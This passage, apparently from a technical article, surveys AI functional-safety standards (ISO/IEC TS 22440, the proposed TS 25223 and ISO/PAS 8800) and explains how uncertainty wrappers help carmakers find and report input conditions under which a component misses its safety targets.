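ISO/IEC TS 22440, also in preparation, covers AI in safety functions more generally. Its three parts contain requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for the part with examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. The published scope of the requirements part covers methods, risk factors and system architectures but does not mention uncertainty. One reason IEC's proposal for TS 25223 gives for a separate document is that TS 22440 and related standards don't consider uncertainty quantification in detail.

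The most relevant document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It has a section on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and another on the role of quantitative targets. But according to its introduction, AI applications are too varied, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Carmakers therefore have to build a separate safety argument for each project.

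Hawkins lists many of the binding requirements in ISO/PAS 8800, and none of them requires an uncertainty estimate at run time. A non-binding annex in the August 2024 draft includes uncertainty quantification as an example measure. A carmaker can therefore use a wrapper as one of its measures but doesn't have to.

Wrappers are particularly useful for meeting one requirement. If a component meets its safety requirements only for some inputs, its developers must identify this and report it to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. A wrapper's tree provides a list of such cases. If the limit is 1% and the leaf for distant signs seen through a dirty lens has a bound of 21%, the vehicle team knows that it needs a lens cleaner, another sensor or a lower speed in that situation. The wrapper is therefore useful during development even if the finished car never calculates an uncertainty.
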